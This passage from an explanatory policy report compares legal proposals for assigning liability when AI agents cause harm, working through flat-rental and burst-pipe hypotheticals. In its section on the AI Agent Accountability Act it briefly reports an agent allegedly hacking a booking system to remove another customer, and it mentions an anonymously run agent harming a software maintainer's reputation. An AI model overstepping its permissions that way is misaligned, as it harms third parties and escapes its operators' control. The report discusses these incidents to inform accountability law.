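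The Commission did not adopt the draft. In 2025 Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. Bertolini recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible for all claims. The operator would compensate the victim, then use contracts and recourse to recover the money from whichever other company was at fault. Businesses know their suppliers and have lawyers, so it makes sense to leave that second dispute to them.

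The 1960 Paris Convention offers a precedent by making the operator of a nuclear installation liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it, and requiring the operator to carry insurance. This works partly because a reactor has a fixed location and a licensed operator, which an AI leasing agent lacks. If the statute defined the operator as whoever controls the system and benefits from it, the landlord, contractor and start-up could each claim that another of them was the operator. The law would need a more mechanical rule, such as requiring one company to register as the operator before the agent may act.

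If the rule covered only high-risk systems, the applicant would first have to prove that refusing her a flat was a high-risk use. But if she succeeded, she wouldn't have to show which agent made the mistake. The operator would answer for the payroll-data firm's error as well, even if it had never heard of the firm.

### Which role failures each rule would cure

| Failure | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Single operator pays |
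|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant role | Mostly cured, since someone usually put the agent to work | Cured only for the products and harms that the statute covers | Cured only for the systems that the statute covers |
| Role without control | Often made worse | Partly cured; developers control the product but not every use | Partly cured if the statute chooses a party with real control |
| Disputed role | Remains when landlord and contractor both use the agent | Remains when several developers' products interact | Cured if registration identifies one operator |
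| Untraceable role-holder | Remains | Often cured for large laboratories, but not for anonymous or foreign developers | Remains if nobody registers |

A registered operator looks best for the applicant, provided the law covers flat rentals and financial losses. Strict developer liability could work nearly as well for the tenant with the burst pipe, but she might still have to prove whether X's or Y's product caused the damage.

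Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, is harder to help. Making the deployer liable gives him nothing while the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun stays anonymous, and a hobbyist who ignores other rules would probably not register either. The AI LEAD Act counts reputational injury as harm, so he could try suing a developer, but he would have to show that it was careless or that its product was defective. The bill lets a deployer be held liable in place of a developer that cannot answer for the harm, but it has no rule for when the developer is well known and the deployer cannot be found.

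Compensation alone would not reverse the decision to refuse the applicant. The operator in Bertolini's proposal is better placed to do that, because the company that takes her claim could also be required to take her complaint, pass it to the right supplier and reverse the refusal while the flat was still available. The operator would need a duty to correct decisions as well as a duty to pay.

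## Proposals that divide or pool responsibility

Making a single operator pay every claim works only if the operator can afford it, and a small letting business may not be able to. Other proposals would divide the loss among the companies in the chain or pay victims from a common fund. A few would make the AI agent itself responsible for the harm.

### One loss under four rules

Suppose a letting contractor uses a start-up's agent to run the heating in a block of flats. One January, a data firm wrongly tells the agent that a flat is empty. The agent turns off the heating, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins $100,000 worth of a neighbour's musical instruments. A court puts 50% of the fault on the start-up, because its agent acted on the report without checking it. It puts 30% on the data firm and 20% on the contractor, which ignored a low-temperature alert. The start-up is insolvent and has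 no insurance. The laboratory that trained the model did nothing wrong.

| Rule | Neighbour receives | Contractor bears | Data firm bears | Laboratory bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $0 |
| Only the contractor is liable, and it can recover at most $2,000 from the data firm | $100,000 | $98,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
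| The laboratory is strictly liable | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

If each company pays only its own share, the neighbour bears the start-up's half of the loss. Joint and several liability lets the neighbour collect the full amount from either solvent company. Assuming, as in the table, that those two then split the missing $50,000 in proportion to their fault, which is 20 to 30, the contractor pays another $20,000 and the data firm another $30,000.

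Someone has to bear the start-up's half of the loss, even if $40,000 sounds harsh for a contractor with a fifth of the fault. The contractor had a say in hiring the start-up and could have asked whether it was insured, while the neighbour had no say. A contractor that will owe $20,000 whether or not the start-up can pay has little reason to ask.

Critics of joint and several liability say it draws lawsuits towards whoever has money. A well-insured data firm with 1% of the fault could face the whole claim. Many American states have restricted the rule for this reason. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half the responsibility, so the neighbour would get $50,000 there.

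Contracts can also undo the division. If the neighbour collects everything from the contractor, and the data firm's terms cap what the contractor can recover at $2,000, the contractor again bears $98,000. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), the model bill for ordinary harm, tries to prevent this. It would void contract terms that limit claims under the Act, along with any promise to cover a frontier developer's liability. A court dividing the loss would consider how much each company contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it could know about the model's behaviour, and how close its actions were to the harm.

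That bill would help the neighbour only if the model itself was defective. It also covers only companies that build, distribute, integrate or deploy the model. The data firm did none of these, so its 30% would probably fall outside the bill. The bill also doesn't settle who absorbs an insolvent company's share. Senator Blackburn's draft would also impose joint and several liability when a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

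### Separate tests for operators and developers

Senators Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would give each company its own test. Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the bill on 1 October 2026. The bill would create criminal and civil liability, but only for hacking incidents, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

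*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the two tests, proposed as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it failed to set reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Roll Call described Hawley's plan for operators more broadly, as liability for "reckless deployment". The difference matters because a person can be reckless without knowing that harm will happen.

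Axios reports an Australian incident that shows how the tests could work. A user asked his agent to get him a place in a fully booked exercise class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. The user would probably not be liable under either version of the operator test, since people don't normally expect a booking request to lead to hacking. The developer's liability would depend on its safeguards and on whether it should have known that the agent could hack. Kajunju argues that companies can no longer plead ignorance after several such incidents. That argument fits the developer test much better than it fits present law, which requires intent.

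The person who lost the place in the class might still have no claim. The current Act generally lets victims sue only over losses of at least $5,000 within a year, or over a few more serious kinds of harm, such as physical injury. Unless the bill changes that threshold, it would mostly help organisations that had to investigate and repair their systems, such as Hugging Face.

The developer test resembles ordinary negligence, which is a common basis for compensation. Serious crimes normally require more than carelessness, but Murphy has warned that executives could go to prison, as 葉 reports. Congress could keep the test for civil claims and require recklessness for criminal charges.

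If a developer took reasonable care and the operator suspected nothing, neither would be liable, and the victim would bear the loss. Trahan's draft would make the developer pay in that case. The neighbour whose instruments were ruined would get nothing under the Hawley–Murphy bill, because nobody hacked anything.

### Small changes to ordinary tort law

Herbosch argues that tort law needs refinement rather than replacement. The argument is economic and distinguishes victims by how much control they had. A driver who chooses an autonomous car can weigh its risks when deciding whether it is worth the price, but a hospital patient may not even know that an AI system is involved. The neighbour is in the patient's position, so any rule that relies on people choosing safer products does not protect the neighbour.

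One of Herbosch's changes would classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law usually applies different tests to manufacturing and design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, and the maker is liable however careful it was. To prove a design defect, the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design.

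Suppose the data firm trained its occupancy model on readings that included no holidays, so the model treats every quiet week as a vacancy. Under Herbosch's classification, the neighbour could win without proving that a better design existed. But the analogy to a cracked bottle is imperfect, because the bottle differs from the one its maker meant to produce, while a firm that deliberately bought cheap data got the model it planned. A court would need some standard for what the data should have contained, and a dispute over that standard would be much like a dispute over design.

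Herbosch also compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused with uncertainty in medical cases about whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Suppose a proper check would have had a 40% chance of catching the data firm's mistake. Under the usual test, the neighbour must show that the check would more likely than not have prevented the flood, so a claim based on the missing check fails. Some American courts instead compensate patients for the chance they lost. The same approach would award the neighbour 40% of the loss, or $40,000.

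Courts have mostly kept that doctrine within medicine. It would help when everyone knows which company was careless but not whether the carelessness made a difference, so it would not help the tenant in the earlier example, who suspects X, Y and Z but doesn't know which of them was careless.

### What Singapore expects of tool suppliers

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is meant to divide responsibility before anything goes wrong. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It is voluntary guidance and gives victims no new right to sue.

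The framework mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents. It advises them to allocate responsibility internally and to settle in their contracts what outside parties owe them, including model developers, agent builders and companies that host tools. The contracts should cover matters such as security, performance guarantees and data protection. The organisation should also check whether a supplier's product offers enough control, for example through access keys with narrow permissions and records of tool calls. If it does not, the organisation should consider giving the agent less to do.

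The contractor in the heating example would therefore ask whether the data firm guarantees its occupancy reports. A small customer on standard terms will probably not get a guarantee, but the advice is still useful because it does not depend on bargaining power. The customer can still bar the agent from turning off heating in freezing weather based on an unguaranteed report, which would have saved the instruments.

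For tool suppliers, the framework works much like Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, since their obligations come from agreements with customers. The data firm would owe nothing to the neighbour under the framework, but a court might treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful business does, which could make negligence somewhat easier to prove.

### Companies that supply one system together

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed a rule for victims who know that a system failed but not which part of it. The rule applies when several companies cooperate, by contract or in a similar way, to provide different elements of a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim shows that at least one element caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable, all the companies that might be responsible are jointly and severally liable.

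The expert group gave the example of a burglar alarm from one company connected to a smart-home system from others. If the alarm fails to alert the police, the homeowner may be unable to find out which product was at fault. The homeowner could rely on *Summers v. Tice* only if every defendant had been careless. The group's rule would require only that one of them was liable, because the companies chose to make their products work together and can investigate the failure more easily than the homeowner.

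A court deciding whether products form a unit would consider whether the companies marketed them together, how much the products depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. A heating agent that the start-up sells with the data firm's occupancy service built in would probably qualify. Two agents that find each other through A2A seconds before cooperating probably would not, because nobody sold them together and each could have chosen many other partners. If technical compatibility were enough, every agent that supports the protocol would belong to the same unit, and its maker could be liable for mistakes made by agents from companies it has never dealt with.

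The expert group would also make members of a unit jointly liable for their combined share when another defendant seeks recourse. Suppose the start-up and the data firm form a unit and the contractor pays the neighbour the full $100,000. The contractor could recover $80,000 from the data firm and bear the remaining $20,000 itself. That seems fairer than a split of $60,000 and $40,000 if the data firm chose the start-up as its business partner and shared in the sales. It would also give companies a good reason to check a partner's finances before offering a joint product, although some might respond by avoiding joint branding while keeping the same technical connection.

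### A presumption against the orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan suggests that legislators extend California's AB 316 with a rule for cases where agents from different companies recruit one another. She offers three options: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer "bears primary responsibility".

In the heating example, the neighbour would have to prove that the start-up's agent ran the task and that the task led to the flood. The start-up would then have to prove that someone else was responsible. Srinivasan does not specify what would rebut the presumption. The start-up would naturally offer a signed handoff log containing the data firm's wrong report, but a court could reasonably ask for more, since the start-up also decided how much its agent should trust such a report.

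The presumption would strengthen the incentive to keep records. At present, a missing log often helps the defendant, because the victim has to prove what happened. Under the presumption, a developer without a log would have trouble shifting responsibility to anyone else. Developers would also have a reason to limit their agents to partners that keep their own logs.

Long chains make the orchestrator harder to identify. The income-checking agent in the rental example takes a task from the leasing agent and may pass part of it to a payroll-data agent, so it can be both a recruit and a recruiter. The simplest answer is to apply the presumption against the developer of the agent that received the task from a human, since there is normally only one. But if that developer is insolvent, as the start-up is, the presumption alone won't compensate the victim. Combining two of Srinivasan's options would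 work better. The companies would be jointly and severally liable to the victim, and the presumption would determine who pays when they later divide the loss.

### Three regimes for three kinds of risk

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose a different form of liability for each way that software and people can act together. They argue that no single rule can cover every case.

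One proposal would make a company that delegates a task to an autonomous agent vicariously liable for the agent's wrongful decisions. It would give the software just enough legal status for a court to treat its conduct as wrongful. Without that status, the analogy to an employer's liability for its employees lacks a wrongdoer for whose conduct the company could be liable.

Sometimes people and software work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions. A leasing team might discuss each applicant with an agent, revise its scoring and let it draft the decision, so that neither the staff nor the agent clearly made it. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the decision to the staff and agent as a unit and hold the companies behind them liable as members of a network. The victim would not have to prove which person or program made the mistake.

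The expert group's proposal keeps each product separate and helps a victim who cannot tell which one failed. Beckers and Teubner's network liability allows for cases where neither product failed on its own, so it can cover the income check that fails although both products work as their makers intended. However, it is difficult to decide who belongs to the network. If membership depends on sharing in the profits, the laboratory may belong to thousands of networks whose work it never sees.

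In their final regime, which covers harm from many interconnected systems, Beckers and Teubner propose a fund that the industry pays for. For example, hundreds of leasing agents might exchange data and treat another agent's refusal as a warning sign. One wrong record could lead to a refusal, that refusal could contribute to three more, and within a week no agent in the city would accept the applicant. No single refusal would have caused her exclusion, and many of the companies would never have heard of each other.

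### How a compensation fund could work

The United States has had a programme that pays compensation for vaccine injuries since 1988. Its fund comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. If the injury and its timing match an official table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the evidence shows another cause. Claimants generally have to go through the programme before they can sue a manufacturer.

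A fund for AI agents modelled on vaccine injury compensation could charge developers or deployers a levy and pay injured people without deciding whose agent was at fault. Listing the harms it covers would be hard, because vaccines have a limited number of known side effects, while agents can break pipes, delete databases and insult volunteers. The fund would also need a rule for separating harm that an agent caused from ordinary misfortune, and its staff could end up investigating the same chains of events that a court would.

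A uniform levy also weakens the incentive to take care, since a careful company pays as much as a reckless one. Basing the levy on each company's past claims would help, but only once there are enough claims to be informative. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares assigning blame, governing through markets and providing quick relief to victims, and calls for more work on how to combine them.

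A backstop fund is one such combination. Britain's motor insurers jointly finance a body that pays the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. The 2019 expert group similarly recommended funds to protect people who are entitled to compensation but cannot collect it. In the heating example, the fund could pay the neighbour $100,000, then recover $20,000 from the contractor and $30,000 from the data firm. It would bear the insolvent start-up's $50,000 share, which is five cents per agent if spread over a million registered agents.

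The fund seems to handle insolvency better than the other proposals do. The neighbour is fully compensated, the solvent companies pay only for their own fault, and the industry covers the shares of its insolvent members. The contractor would again have little reason to check whether the start-up was insured, but the fund could require insurance as a condition of registering an agent. The fund could also help people like Shambaugh if it covered untraceable operators, although few funds pay for damage to reputation.

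### Making the agent itself answerable

Some agents may have no owner to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court will find no person to hold responsible. Leibo and colleagues propose giving such agents a limited form of legal personhood.

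They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, so an agent could make contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote. They do not claim that the agent is conscious. Their main precedent is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship because its owner may be abroad or behind several shell companies. If nobody appears to defend the ship, the court can have it seized and sold. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's operating capital or order the "arrest" of its core software.

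Maritime arrest works because a ship is valuable and cannot be copied. An agent can move its money in seconds, and its owner may have another copy. If the heating agent were liable in its own name and held $500, the neighbour would get $500 and bear the other $99,500, and shutting the agent down would not help pay for the instruments.

Businesses could also use such entities to escape liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The man behind the taxi business had allegedly divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two taxis and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. A company could similarly assign each risky task to a separate agent and abandon whichever one caused a disaster.

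In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein avoid part of this problem by proposing an "algorithmic corporation" that AI agents would run but humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear, registration would connect each agent's actions to a legal entity and a human owner. Victims could also seek compensation from the corporation's property.

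The corporation might still own too little to pay the neighbour in full. A legislature could require it to have a minimum amount of capital or insurance before it starts work. Insurance of $100,000 would cover the neighbour's whole loss, but it would do so equally well if the contractor had bought it. A separate entity is most useful when no human or company behind the agent can be found, yet such agents are the least likely to be registered.

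Another proposal gives agents duties without rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes agents as "legal actors" on which the law imposes duties directly. The aim is to judge an agent's conduct as legal or illegal, so that developers can build agents to follow the law. An agent with no rights could not own anything, so it could not compensate the neighbour. But its breach could be the wrongful act that vicarious liability requires, and a company would then pay, much as Beckers and Teubner suggest. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute bill would bar states from treating an AI model as a legal person for any purpose.

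### The proposals compared

Most of these proposals are about money. A rule that pays the neighbour in full may do nothing for the refused rental applicant, so the last column covers how each proposal would affect her. The row for shares of fault describes a general rule, not a particular bill.

| Proposal | Who pays first | What the victim must prove | If a liable party is insolvent | Incentive to take care | Effect on contestability |
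|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer answers like an employer | Deployer | Careless conduct by the agent, judged by a human standard | Victim bears the loss if it is the deployer | Strong for deployers; weak for suppliers with liability caps | A known place to complain, but perhaps no power to fix the error |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defect | Deployer can stand in for the developer | Strong for developers | Little |
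| Strict developer liability, as in the CLAIM draft and ARCH Act | Developer | Covered harm and its cause | Low risk with large laboratories, except in a catastrophe | Strong for developers; weaker for deployers | Little |
| Single registered operator | Operator | Harm from a covered system | Compulsory insurance pays | Strong for the operator; reaches others through recourse | Good, if the operator must also correct decisions |
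| Shares of fault only | Each company at fault | Each company's fault | Victim bears the missing share | Moderate; little reason to check partners' finances | None |
| Joint and several liability along the chain | Any liable company the victim chooses | A legal ground for holding each company liable | Solvent companies bear the missing share | Strong, including in the choice of partners | Little |
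| AI Agent Accountability Act | Whoever fails its own test | Hacking, plus the operator's state of mind or the developer's poor safeguards | Unclear | Strong, but only against hacking | None |
| Herbosch's changes to tort law | Company that is careless or sold a defective product | Less than now about training data and causation | Ordinary rules apply | Stronger for developers' choice of data | None |
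| Singapore's framework | Whoever existing law makes liable | Same as now | Same as now | Moderate, because it is voluntary | Some, if contracts require suppliers to help with corrections |
| Commercial and technological unit | Any member of the unit | That at least one element caused the harm in a way that creates liability | Other members pay | Strong within the unit; may discourage joint products | Little |
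| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer | Orchestrator's developer | That its agent ran the task that led to the harm | Victim must pursue other companies | Strong; rewards good logs | Some, through better records |
| Beckers and Teubner's network liability | Companies in the network | A wrongful result from the combined work of people and software | Depends on whether members cover each other | Shared, so possibly diluted | Little |
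| Compensation fund | Fund | Covered harm | Fund pays | Weak unless levies reflect risk or the fund seeks recourse | None; companies may have less need to explain |
| Legal personhood or an algorithmic corporation | The agent's legal entity | A breach by the entity | High risk without required capital or insurance | Weak if owners can abandon the entity | A stable address, but no guarantee of a correction |
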